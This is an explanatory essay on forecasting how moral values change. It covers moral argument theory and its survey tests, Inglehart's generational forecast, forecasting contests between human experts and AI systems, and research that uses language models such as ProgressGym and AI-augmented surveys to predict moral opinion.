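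How people can act on a forecast of future values depends on how certain it is. Someone confident that people in 2100 would condemn factory farming, and for good reasons, might stop supporting it today. Someone who suspects only that some common practice will look terrible doesn't know which one to give up, but could still hold current beliefs less firmly and favour institutions that can change course. Danaher and Hopster compare how easily the Irish and American constitutions can change. Irish voters can amend theirs by a simple majority, and Danaher thinks they have done so more than a dozen times in 20 years. Amending the American constitution takes such large majorities that it has hardly changed in half a century.

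How people can use a forecast of future values also depends on their view of morality. Someone who believes humanity is gradually discovering moral truths can treat a forecast of future moral opinion as evidence about what is right, while someone who thinks morality depends on each society has less reason to defer to a later one. Danaher holds that axiological futurism is compatible with either view, because even believers in eternal moral truths must admit that people's beliefs about them change.

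Using future values as a guide is also difficult because present choices help to create them. In an extreme case described in the Turku post, a society could bring about a moral catastrophe and, in the process, change its values so much that its members regard the outcome as perfect. Their approval would not be evidence that the society had chosen well. The author concludes that people have to decide for themselves what kind of future is ethically acceptable.

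Deliberately shaping future values raises other objections. Rini (2015) warns that people who benefit from existing power structures would probably control the technology for doing so, and might use it to produce generations less willing to question oppressive norms. Even well-meant influence may be disrespectful, since later people could resent it but be unable to escape it. But doing nothing also shapes future values, so these objections are a better argument for leaving later generations room to disagree than for ignoring the subject.

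### Values in the far future

Some of the people most interested in axiological futurism are longtermists, who think that improving the very long-run future is one of the most important things people can do. The topic's page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, calls predicting future agents' moral preferences essential for choosing longtermist priorities. Buhler (2023) explains why in *Predicting what future people value*. Humanity might settle space and create things on an astronomical scale, and whether that would be good depends largely on what the settlers value. Helping humanity expand looks better if the settlers will probably care about suffering than if they will not.

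Buhler argues against the view that future values will be either much like today's or impossible to predict. Values have changed throughout history, and people tend to underestimate how much more they will change. Buhler's proposed research questions include whether this change will speed up or stop, whether some improbable future values are important enough to plan for, and whether competition will favour certain values.

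The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already explored the last question, considering how evolutionary pressure might replace compassion with values more useful in a race to colonise space. Like Morris, they rely on selection, which can have a powerful effect even when the advantage is small. Suppose 1 per cent of a population holds values that make the group grow by 2 per cent a year, while everyone else grows in number by 1 per cent. After 500 years, the small group would make up about 58 per cent of the total.

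That calculation assumes that children keep their parents' values, that nobody in the majority changes sides, and that the majority never acts to stop the trend. If any of these assumptions is false, the forecast may be wrong. The argument is best read as a conditional forecast that if groups compete freely for a long time and pass on their values reliably, the values that help groups expand will spread.

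When a reader of *Predicting what future people value* asked what the field had achieved, Buhler replied that Hanson and Bostrom had raised important considerations but had not made "successful predictions". In a later exchange in the comments, Buhler was more sympathetic to a version of the sceptical view that the post criticises. Although nobody alive today will be able to check a forecast about the values of people settling other stars, researchers can test the assumptions behind it, for example by measuring how many children raised in fast-growing religious communities keep their parents' values as adults.

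## Statistical forecasts of moral opinion

A forecaster who looks only ten years ahead can use opinion polls and later check whether the forecast was right. Around 2020, social scientists began to publish such forecasts of values, with numbers and dates. The most tested method uses moral argument theory, which Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and Irina Vartanova developed at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Unlike the inventory of recurring arguments, the theory is meant to predict which side of a debate will gain supporters, and how fast.

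### Why one side gains supporters

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, start from four assumptions:

1. People hear arguments for different opinions in daily life, from other people or from the media.
2. Liberals and conservatives both accept some kinds of argument as morally relevant, namely those about harm, violence, fairness and liberty. Other kinds, such as arguments about authority and purity, matter only to conservatives.
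3. People generally agree on which kinds of argument can justify which opinion. On any issue, one side is therefore easier to justify with the widely accepted kinds. That side has the "argument advantage".
4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear a kind of argument that they consider relevant.

In the debate on same-sex marriage, supporters mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority. A liberal who hears both sides will find only the supporters' arguments relevant. A conservative might be persuaded by either side, depending on which they hear more often. As liberals change their minds, conservatives hear the case for same-sex marriage more often, and some of them change their minds too.

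Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, express this last step as an equation. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion with the argument advantage, and let *q* be the share of liberals in the population. In each period, the share of conservatives who hold the opinion changes by

*d* × *s* × *q* × (*l* − *c*)

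where *d* is the chance that someone hears an argument for another person's opinion and *s* is the chance that a relevant argument changes their mind. The result is positive whenever the opinion is more popular among liberals than among conservatives, so in this model conservatives follow liberals after a delay. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024), in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, compared this pattern with American survey data on 55 issues and found that it generally held. The two groups moved in the same direction at different times, so the gap between them first widened and then narrowed.

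The evidence for the assumptions themselves is less consistent. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that liberals sometimes treat things as sacred, and that experiments on how people respond to different kinds of argument have had mixed results. They put more weight on Jansson and Strimling's *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, an experiment that covered a broader set of issues. In that experiment, the widely accepted arguments were generally more persuasive, especially among liberals.

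### Measuring argument advantage

To measure argument advantage, the researchers ask people a yes-or-no moral question and show them a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". Participants tick the arguments that support their own answer, then those they expect the other side to use. For each widely accepted argument, the researchers subtract the share of participants who linked it to one side from the share who linked it to the other. The average of these differences is the argument advantage, which can range from −1 to 1.

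Here is a shortened example with invented figures, for the opinion that doctors should be allowed to end the lives of incurably ill patients who ask for it:

| Kind of argument | Linked to allowing it | Linked to banning it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 50% | 45% | 0.05 |
| Fairness | 35% | 20% | 0.15 |
| Liberty | 55% | 15% | 0.40 |
| **Average** | | | **0.20** |

Participants also see arguments about authority and purity, but these do not count towards the score. The score does not depend on whether the arguments are good, and a participant can tick an argument without agreeing with it. This may be why men and women, young and old, and supporters and opponents of an opinion all give it nearly the same score.

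### From argument advantage to a forecast

Strimling and colleagues convert the popularity of an opinion, *y*, into a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds that a person holds it:

logit(*y*) = ln(*y* / (1 − *y*))

They then assume that the logit changes by the same amount, *c*, every year. After *n* years,

logit(*y* after *n* years) = logit(*y* today) + *c* × *n*

The yearly drift *c* depends on the argument advantage, *AA*:

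*c* = α + β × *AA*

To find α and β, they estimated each opinion's past trend and fitted a straight line relating trend to argument advantage across 97 opinions. With data up to 2018, α was 0.00 and β was 0.24, so an argument advantage of 0.2 gives a drift of about 0.05 a year.

If 60 per cent of people now support letting doctors end such patients' lives, the logit is 0.41. After ten years it is 0.91, or about 71 per cent support. With the same drift, an opinion that starts at 90 per cent reaches only about 94 per cent. Using the logit makes opinions change fastest when the population is evenly split and keeps forecasts between zero and 100 per cent.

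The forecast's direction comes almost entirely from what participants say about arguments, while past polls determine how fast opinion moves for a given argument advantage. A forecaster can therefore use the method on a question no pollster has asked before, if someone measures current opinion and the argument advantage.

### Testing the forecasts on American opinion

Strimling and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones, the no-change benchmark and an extension of each opinion's own past trend. They tested all three on the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans many of the same moral questions since the 1970s, usually every two years.

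They measure error by the mean squared deviation, which is the average, across all the opinions, of the squared difference in percentage points between the forecast and the poll. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. Misses of 2 and 6 points, for example, give (4 + 36) / 2 = 20.

First they ran a backtest, using polls up to an earlier year to forecast 63 opinions in 2018. Then they published forecasts of 102 opinions for every second year from 2020 to 2030. They preregistered the first test of these forecasts, fixing the forecasts and the scoring rule before the new survey data came out.

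| Period | Opinions | No change | Past trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018 | 63 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| 2012 to 2018 | 63 | 44.7 | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| 2014 to 2018 | 63 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 63 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 2018 to 2021 (preregistered) | 60 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 2018 to 2021, without 14 opinions tied to major events | 46 | 21.3 | 18.3 | 15.7 |

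In the backtest, argument advantage helped most over long periods. Its typical error over eight years (the square root of the mean squared error) was 4.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the no-change benchmark. Over two years, opinion moved so little that the argument and trend methods performed almost the same.

The backtest was easier than a real forecast. The researchers measured argument advantage years after 2010, so participants had already seen opinion shift on issues such as gay rights. If that affected which arguments they linked to each side, the "forecast" used some information about the outcome. The preregistered test doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence.

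The pandemic delayed the 2020 survey used in that test. It ran from December 2020 to May 2021, so the researchers extended their forecasts by a year. The survey organisation also replaced face-to-face interviews with a web questionnaire, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent. Some of the apparent changes in opinion may therefore reflect differences in who answered, or in what people will admit to an interviewer.

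The argument method met the researchers' criterion for success by narrowly beating the no-change benchmark. Its typical error was 5.4 points, against 5.7 for the benchmark, and it did no better than extending past trends. However, it got the direction of change right for 68 per cent of the opinions, compared with 60 per cent for past trends.

Some of the largest errors were on questions about free speech for people who want the military to overthrow the government. The argument method did worse than the benchmark on these questions, probably because a mob attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, while the survey was under way. Opinions about police violence and the treatment of Black Americans had also shifted after the murder of George Floyd. When the researchers left out 14 opinions connected with such events, the argument method clearly beat both alternatives and predicted the direction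 of change correctly 76 per cent of the time.

Leaving those opinions out is a reasonable way to test the theory, which is about slow trends, not sudden events. But the researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, and someone using a forecast cannot know in advance which opinions to leave out.

A tougher benchmark would be the rule that every opinion becomes more liberal. This rule might predict the direction of change about as well as the theory does, because American opinion on moral issues has become more liberal for decades with few exceptions, and the liberal side usually has the argument advantage. The better evidence for the theory is that it also helps to predict how fast opinions change. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.79 between the argument advantage of 35 American policies and their trends in support.

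### Opinion since 2021

Strimling and colleagues expected the difference between their method and past trends to become detectable from 2022. The data for a longer test now exist. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, says in *America's Social Mirror* (2025) that it has released the 2024 results and that it combined web and face-to-face interviews in both 2022 and 2024. Nobody appears to have published a full score of the forecasts for either year. A policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies reports only the 2021 result.

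Same-sex relations would be one of the most important items in such a score, because acceptance of them has one of the largest argument advantages. In the General Social Survey's *homosex* record, about one in ten people called such relations "not wrong at all" in 1973. The share reached about 62 per cent in 2021, and the argument method forecast opinion on homosexuality that year to within about 2 points. But by 2024 the share had fallen to about 55 per cent, slightly lower than in 2018, so any forecast of a rise between those two years did worse than the no-change benchmark.

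Other polls show the same reversal. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who considered gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 per cent in 2022 to 62 per cent in May 2026. Acceptance fell by 21 points among Republicans, to 35 per cent, and hardly changed among Democrats, at 81 per cent.

The 21-point fall in acceptance among Republicans over four years is a problem for the theory's mechanism as well as for one forecast. Under the theory's equation for conservatives, their acceptance cannot fall while acceptance among liberals is higher. Republicans are not exactly the same group as moral conservatives, and some people may have changed party, but so large a fall is hard to explain in this way. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders campaigned against diversity programmes. The theory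 leaves out some influences, including statements by political leaders.

Strimling and colleagues can reply that such influences are temporary and that the steady effect of arguments will eventually be stronger. If so, acceptance should start rising again, and the reply would be stronger if they gave a date. Meanwhile, support for allowing abortion for any reason rose from about 50 per cent in 2018 to 60 per cent in 2024, the direction expected from its argument advantage. One reversal therefore doesn't refute the method, and someone should score the forecasts for all the items.

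### Ninety-four societies

The 2025 study tests whether the theory applies outside the United States. Strimling and colleagues used data from 94 societies to estimate how opinion had changed on 33 moral questions from international surveys that began in the 1980s. They measured argument advantage by asking 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments applied to each side. The two countries' scores were almost identical.

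Across all 33 questions, the correlation between argument advantage and change in opinion was 0.63. In the two smaller datasets that the researchers chose for their preregistered analysis, it was 0.87 for 10 questions and 0.54 for 15. Opinion also moved faster towards the advantaged side in societies where people relied more on arguments about harm and fairness than on arguments about authority, loyalty and purity.

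These results are about changes that had already happened, so they are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Each question also enters the correlation twice, once from each side, which means that the correlation partly rewards getting the direction right. Some of the individual results are more informative:

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in the odds of agreement over ten years |
|---|---|---|
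| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | × 1.9 |
| Immigrants should have the same rights | 0.47 | × 0.8 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | × 1.4 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | × 1.7 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | × 0.8 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | × 1.2 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | × 0.7 |

A number above 1 means that the opinion became more popular. The theory fits the results for homosexuality, divorce and gender roles well. Opinion on soft drugs moved much faster than its modest argument advantage would suggest. Acceptance of beating children rose in the societies with data, although the opposing position clearly has the argument advantage.

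The clearest failure is the forecast about equal rights for legal immigrants. The arguments strongly favour equal rights, but support fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that support fell because the number of migrants had grown and people worried about the economic and social consequences, so they were applying their moral arguments to different facts.

### Inglehart's generational forecast

Inglehart made a much earlier value forecast in 1971. He thought that people who grow up in hard times give priority to economic and physical security for the rest of their lives, while people who grow up prosperous care more about freedom, self-expression and having a say, which he called post-materialist values. Since young people in Western Europe had grown up much richer than their grandparents, he predicted that post-materialist values would spread as the older generations died.

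Inglehart measured materialist and post-materialist values by asking people to choose the two most important of four national goals: maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices, and protecting free speech. He classed those who chose order and prices as materialists, and those who chose more say and free speech as post-materialists. Around 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by roughly four to one in the Western European countries he studied. By the early 2000s the two groups were about equal, and in 2008 Inglehart concluded that the predicted change had occurred.

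This forecast was impressive because it was made decades ahead and gave a cause. It also came closer to predicting an axiology than the forecasts by Strimling and colleagues did, because it was about how people rank values rather than what they think of one practice. But critics pointed out that one of the four goals is fighting rising prices, so people may look less materialist only because inflation has fallen.

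Generational replacement is too slow to explain the fastest changes. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022. About 45 per cent of American adults in 2022 had turned 18 since 1996. If 80 per cent of this group supported same-sex marriage and support among older adults had stayed at 27 per cent, total support would have been only about 51 per cent. Many older people must have changed their minds, as moral argument theory implies.

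Strimling and colleagues also object that Inglehart's followers have listed norms that should change in a certain direction but have not explained why some change faster than others. But Inglehart's theory has the advantage of including a material cause, so a forecaster could use it to estimate how values would change if a technology made a country much richer or put many young people out of work. If a generation grew up poorer than its parents, Inglehart would expect it to care more about security and less about self-expression, while moral argument theory gives no reason to expect the trend to reverse.

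### Norms of everyday behaviour

Most moral surveys cover contested issues such as abortion. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies on how appropriate it is to do ordinary things in ordinary places, such as singing in a library or eating on a bus. It compares the answers for 12 of these behaviours with a survey from 2000 to 2003. The main comparison covers 22 societies.

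Eriksson and colleagues based their predictions in this study on Inglehart's theory, not on argument advantage. The theory implies that as countries develop, people care more about liberty and harm to others and less about purity. The researchers therefore predicted that norms would become more permissive overall, stricter about inconsiderate behaviour, and more relaxed about vulgar behaviour.

The first two predictions were right, although the overall shift towards permissiveness was only 0.03 points on a six-point scale. The third was wrong, since people had become less tolerant of vulgar behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of offending others, and so as a kind of harm. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the prediction had failed. If forecasters can reclassify a behaviour from impure to harmful once they know the result,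 almost any change will fit the theory.

The changes for particular behaviours were larger and very consistent between countries. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, while flirting and arguing became less acceptable in most of them. Listening to music on headphones became more acceptable in 21 of the 22, with an average rise of about half a point. Smartphones and streaming probably contributed by making headphones common, but the study did not test this. The study also covered mobile phone use, but the earlier survey did not, so the change cannot be measured. Researchers who want to know how a technology alters everyday norms have to ask about it before most people use it.

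### Experts against simple benchmarks

Many governments and companies would ask an expert to forecast opinion instead of using an equation. The Forecasting Collaborative, a group of researchers, tested experts in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). In the first of two tournaments, which began in 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received past data and made monthly forecasts for the next year. Their subjects included Americans' political preferences, polarisation, life satisfaction, and racial and gender bias. In the second tournament, 120 teams made forecasts with six months of new data.

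On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical methods, such as using the historical average or extending a straight line. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of about 800 members of the public. Teams were more accurate if they had expertise in the subject, combined several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

The tournaments lasted only a year, and real changes in attitudes over so short a time are usually small compared with the noise in the polls. Strimling and colleagues had the same difficulty over two years. The result shows that experts' forecasts need to be compared with the no-change benchmark, but not that experts would fail over a decade. Forecasts by language models, which researchers have begun to collect, need the same comparison.

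### Issues that a new technology creates

The equations of moral argument theory contain no term for technology. In the model, opinion changes because people keep exchanging a fixed set of arguments. The policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies advises against using the model to predict opinion on technology. But many disputes about technology are also moral disputes, and Strimling and colleagues say the method works for moral issues that have no polling history, which raises the question of how well it would predict opinion on these disputes.

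Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether people will accept editing the genes of embryos to prevent disease. A survey finds that 40 per cent approve now. Participants link arguments about harm mainly to a ban, because the procedure might injure the child, so approval has an argument advantage of −0.1. With the American value of β, the drift is −0.024 a year, and the forecaster predicts that approval will fall to about 34 per cent in ten years.

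Suppose that after three years, trials show the procedure is safe. The main argument about harm then favours approval, because editing would spare children a disease, and the argument advantage rises to 0.2. With this new figure applied to the remaining seven years, approval ends at about 46 per cent. The original forecast missed by 12 points and got the direction of change wrong, while the no-change benchmark missed by only 6 points.

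These numbers are invented, but new technologies often change the facts in this way. Before the first IVF baby was born, people could reasonably fear that such children would be unhealthy. The immigration result suggests that changing facts can make a forecast wrong even on an old issue. Strimling and colleagues note that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same. They infer from steady trends in American opinion that the advantages are fairly stable, but those trends are mostly on familiar issues such as abortion and the death penalty.

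The starting figure is also less reliable for a new technology. People who have thought little about embryo editing may give answers that depend heavily on how the pollster describes it. Opinion could then change quickly as people learn what the technology is, even if no moral argument has persuaded them.

The method might still be useful if forecasters combine it with the inventory of recurring arguments. The objection that people should not play God resembles the purity arguments that many liberals find irrelevant. If opposition to a technology relies mainly on such objections, moral argument theory implies that it will slowly weaken, as supporters of the habituation argument expect. Objections about safety or the gap between rich and poor appeal to harm and fairness, so they should last as long as people think the facts support them. This could help explain why IVF became ordinary while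 many Europeans still distrust genetically modified crops, though nobody measured argument advantage when either debate began.

Researchers could measure opinion and argument advantage on 20 moral questions about emerging technologies, publish forecasts, and repeat both measurements every two years. If the argument advantages stayed stable, the existing method might work for technology. If they changed, researchers could check whether the changes followed events such as a successful trial or a serious accident. If so, forecasters would need to predict those events first, and could give a separate forecast of opinion for each possible outcome.

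## Using AI systems to forecast value change

Moral argument theory requires new survey data for every question, and regular surveys of moral opinion go back only a few decades. Language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, might help with both problems. Their training text includes centuries of moral argument, and they can answer questions that no pollster has asked. Researchers have used them to extend long moral trends, fill gaps in surveys and write scenarios. Other AI systems now rival the best human forecasters on questions about current events.

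### Models of nine centuries

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned moral history into a forecasting exercise. They worried that AI systems trained on today's opinions would repeat them to users and so entrench today's moral mistakes. A system that could anticipate moral change might avoid this.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents, nearly all in English. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained Meta's language model Llama 3 on that century's texts. Each of the nine resulting models represents the people of its century. The researchers gave each model about 5,000 moral questions and condensed the answers into 19 numbers that measure, for example, the weight given to loyalty or fairness.

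They then set three tasks for a separate AI model that moves through history one century at a time. In the first, the model's values have to stay close to those of the current century. In the second, the model's values have to come close to those of later centuries. In the third, the model also influences the people it learns from.

For the second task, the simplest method is to train the AI model on the current century's answers, which amounts to the no-change benchmark. Two other methods extrapolate from past answers to moral questions with two options, which the researchers code as +1 and −1. One extends a straight line through the last two centuries. If the answer was −1 in the 17th century and +1 in the 18th, the line reaches +3 in the 19th, so the training data includes the +1 answer three times. The other fits a curve to the last three centuries and extends it two centuries ahead.

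Both methods of extrapolation have odd consequences. A straight line through values of +1 and −1 can strengthen the latest answer but never reverse it. The curve can reverse an answer, but sometimes for no good reason. If the answers in three successive centuries are −1, +1 and +1, the curve falls to −5 two centuries later. Someone using it would predict that a society that had changed its mind once and kept its new view for a century would return to the old one.

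The table shows the best scores on the second task, out of a maximum of 45. RLHF and DPO are two standard ways of training a model on people's preferences.

| Method | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the current century | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Curve, two centuries ahead | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Extrapolating raised scores with RLHF and slightly lowered them with DPO, but the highest score came from forecasting no change. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their century models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. On some groups of questions, all nine models gave very similar answers, which makes the no-change forecast hard to beat.

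The scoring rule counts closeness to later centuries as "progress", so an AI model would earn as many points for anticipating a moral decline as for anticipating an improvement. Scoring both equally is right for a value forecast, but it makes the name misleading.

### Filling gaps in opinion surveys

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, studied a much shorter period with better data. They used the answers of 68,846 Americans to 3,699 questions in the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. The survey asked most of these questions only once or twice, so there are many gaps to fill. Their method has four steps:

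1. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, converts the wording of each question into a list of numbers, so that the system can use similarities in meaning.
2. The system also gives every respondent and every survey year a list of numbers, and adjusts these until they fit the answers people actually gave.
3. A neural network combines the three lists to estimate the probability that a certain person would agree with a certain statement in a certain year.
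4. The researchers average these probabilities, weighting the respondents so that they represent the population.

Kim and Lee tested the system by hiding some of the real answers from it and having it predict them. They report its AUC, which is the chance that it rates a random person who agreed as more likely to agree than a random person who disagreed, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What was hidden | AUC for individuals | National results predicted to within 5 points |
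|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| All answers to a question in one year | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| All answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | 17.5% |

The last row matters most for forecasting opinion about new technologies, because they raise questions that no survey has asked. Even when answers within 10 points counted as correct, the system was right only about a third of the time. Forecasting opinion about a new technology would probably be harder than this test, because the hidden questions resembled others in the survey, and Kim and Lee warn that their test does not cover entirely new topics. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so these figures may understate what current systems can do.

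Some of the tests resembled forecasting in that the hidden year came after every year in which the system had seen the question. The average error in these tests was about 5 points, but the system had seen the same people's answers to other questions from the hidden year. To predict support for same-sex marriage in 2018, for example, it could use what those respondents said in 2018 about sex, religion and politics. Removing the 50 most closely related questions hardly reduced accuracy, so the system was not relying on a few near-duplicates. But someone forecasting opinion in 2036 has no answers from 2036, and the system would have no list of numbers for that year.

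Where the survey had asked a question several times, a simple trend line did about as well as the language model. The model was most useful for questions with one or two years of data, where a trend line is unreliable or impossible. For example, in 1996 the General Social Survey stopped asking about busing children to other districts to integrate schools. Gallup asked a similar question in 2019, and the model's estimate for that year was close to Gallup's result. But opinion seems to have changed little in between, so the no-change benchmark might also have done well.

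The system also understates how much people within a demographic group disagree, so a forecaster who relied on it could get the average right but miss a growing split. The system is less accurate for racial minorities, poorer people and political independents.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) proposes a safeguard against such errors. Researchers use a model to predict the answers of a large population, then interview a smaller random sample and measure how far off the predictions were. Suppose the model predicts 60 per cent support in the population and 58 per cent among the people interviewed, but only 52 per cent of those people are in favour. The researchers then lower the population estimate by 6 points, to 54. This works for estimates of present opinion, but a forecast for 2036 can't be corrected this way until people can be interviewed in 2036.

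### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can also write stories about the future, a task that takes people a lot of time. In *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger used scenarios written by a wide range of people to explore how generative AI might affect the news, and identified 50 types of impact, grouped under 10 themes.

In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), researchers then used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write 150 pairs of scenarios based on that list. The first scenario in each pair shows a harm, and the second shows the same situation after a new law, so readers can judge how much the law would help. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the 10 general themes, it produced fewer kinds of impact and less detail, so the people who wrote the original scenarios had done much of the anticipating.

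*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) has a model write a story with a setting, characters and a plot, and then rewrite it as if certain rules had become law, such as a duty on publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-written articles. The prompt forbids analysis, solutions and characters who reflect on the implications. This stops the model from lecturing the reader, but it also makes it difficult to show anyone's moral views changing, so these scenarios are closer to issue forecasts than to techno-moral scenarios.

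Researchers could change the prompt to ask for characters in 2045 who disagree with today's readers about privacy. They could even generate a thousand endings and count them. The count would show which endings the model tends to write, which depends on its training and the wording of the prompt. If 700 of the stories ended with people indifferent to privacy, that would not mean the outcome had a 70 per cent chance.

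### AI forecasters in open contests

In forecasting contests, entrants give probabilities, which organisers score against events. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on topical questions, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

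In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment, which sells their forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that contest questions are short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its objection is correct and matters a great deal for forecasts of values.

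Metaculus sorted the questions in its spring 2026 tournament into 17 categories. None covered moral attitudes, though a question about them could have come under social sciences. All 297 scored questions were about events that would be settled between January and May. A typical one asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Moral opinion usually changes very little in so short a time. In the standard prompt for its own AI forecasters, Metaculus states that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This is sound advice for a question about next month, but over 30 years it could lead a forecaster to miss a change like the one in Dutch sexual morality.

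Forecasts about technology and values usually depend on a condition, such as "if most employers offer brain implants". Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because the condition is often never met.

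The contests show that AI systems can combine news, past frequencies and current trends about as well as the best human forecasters. That skill may well carry over to forecasting moral opinion, but this needs testing. Researchers could have several AI systems predict the next General Social Survey results for the opinions that Strimling and colleagues have already forecast to 2030. They could then score the AI systems, the argument method and the no-change benchmark on the same questions.

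### When the model has already seen the outcome

Waiting for new surveys takes years, so researchers are tempted to test AI models on the past. The danger is that a model's training text may include the outcome, a problem known as leakage. It can happen like this:

1. A researcher wants to know how well a model forecasts moral opinion, and chooses changes between 2018 and 2024.
2. The model's training text runs to 2025. It includes news reports of the 2024 polls and articles explaining why opinion moved.
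3. The researcher gives the model only the polls up to 2018 and asks for a forecast.
4. The model produces an accurate figure, partly because the answer was in its training text.
5. The researcher concludes that it can forecast, and trusts its prediction for 2036, which no text contains.

Leakage on only some of the questions can make a model look better at forecasting than it is. Suppose a model has in effect memorised the results for 40 per cent of the questions and misses those by 1 point, while its real forecasts for the rest miss by 6. Its average error is 4 points, so it appears to beat a no-change benchmark that misses by 5 points on every question, although its real forecasts are worse.

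The century models in *ProgressGym* have this problem severely. Qiu and colleagues trained each one on the writings of its century, but they started from Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on modern text. The 17th-century model had therefore already processed accounts of the abolition of slavery and of votes for women. The researchers also used a modern language model to clean the old texts and modernize archaic English, which could have introduced modern ideas. Training a separate model from scratch for each century would avoid the effects of Llama 3's earlier training, but far too little text survives from the early centuries to train a capable model.

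Kim and Lee used the 2021 survey to check whether their system had simply memorised published results, since its language models' training text ended in September of that year or earlier. The system was no less accurate for 2021 than for other years, which suggests that it had not.

Recent training text can also improve a model's forecasts even if it doesn't include the outcome. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, notes that a model trained closer to the test dates has more information about the news of the period and can search for evidence more effectively. Comparing older and newer models on the same questions can therefore exaggerate how much forecasting skill has improved.

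SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026) avoids leakage by using unpublished survey records from the World Bank and two United Nations agencies. Entrants predict the answers of about 40,000 people in 14 countries. This is a fair test of whether a model can represent people who are difficult to survey. But those people have already answered, so it doesn't test whether a model can predict changes in their views.

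Another solution is to use old models. If a model's training text ended in 2021 and nobody has updated it or given it internet access, it has to forecast 2026 without information about what happened in between. Researchers could ask several such models how American acceptance of same-sex relations would change after 2021. A model that only extended the long rise in acceptance would have missed the recent fall.

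### When the model changes the opinion it forecasts

A widely used model can also affect the opinions that researchers want it to predict. Qiu and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which writing with an opinionated language model changed people's own views. If millions of people consult the same few models, even a small effect on each person could shift national opinion.

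The third task in *ProgressGym* simulates this in four steps, which repeat for each century:

1. The AI model learns from the current century's answers to moral questions.
2. The model that stands in for people learns from the next century's answers, which represents ordinary historical change.
3. The same stand-in then learns from the AI model's answers, which represents the influence of AI.
4. The researchers compare the stand-in's values with those of the real centuries.

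If the AI model repeats the values of its own time, step 3 partly undoes the change in step 2. Qiu and colleagues call the extreme case "value lock-in". As a remedy, they propose training AI models on forecast values instead of current ones. This made little difference in the simulation. The best method with extrapolation scored 39.0 out of 45, and the best without it scored 38.6.

A simple equation shows what such influence does to a forecast. Let *y* be the level of support there would be without the model, *m* the level of support that the model's answers push people towards, and *k* the strength of its influence, from 0 to 1. Actual support is then

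*y* + *k* × (*m* − *y*)

Suppose a model forecasts that 60 per cent of people will approve of a practice, and its developers train it to answer moral questions in line with that forecast. Without the model, 50 per cent would approve. If the model's answers close 30 per cent of that gap (*k* = 0.3), approval reaches 53 per cent, and the forecast misses by 7 points instead of 10. The forecast seems more accurate only because the model has moved opinion towards it.

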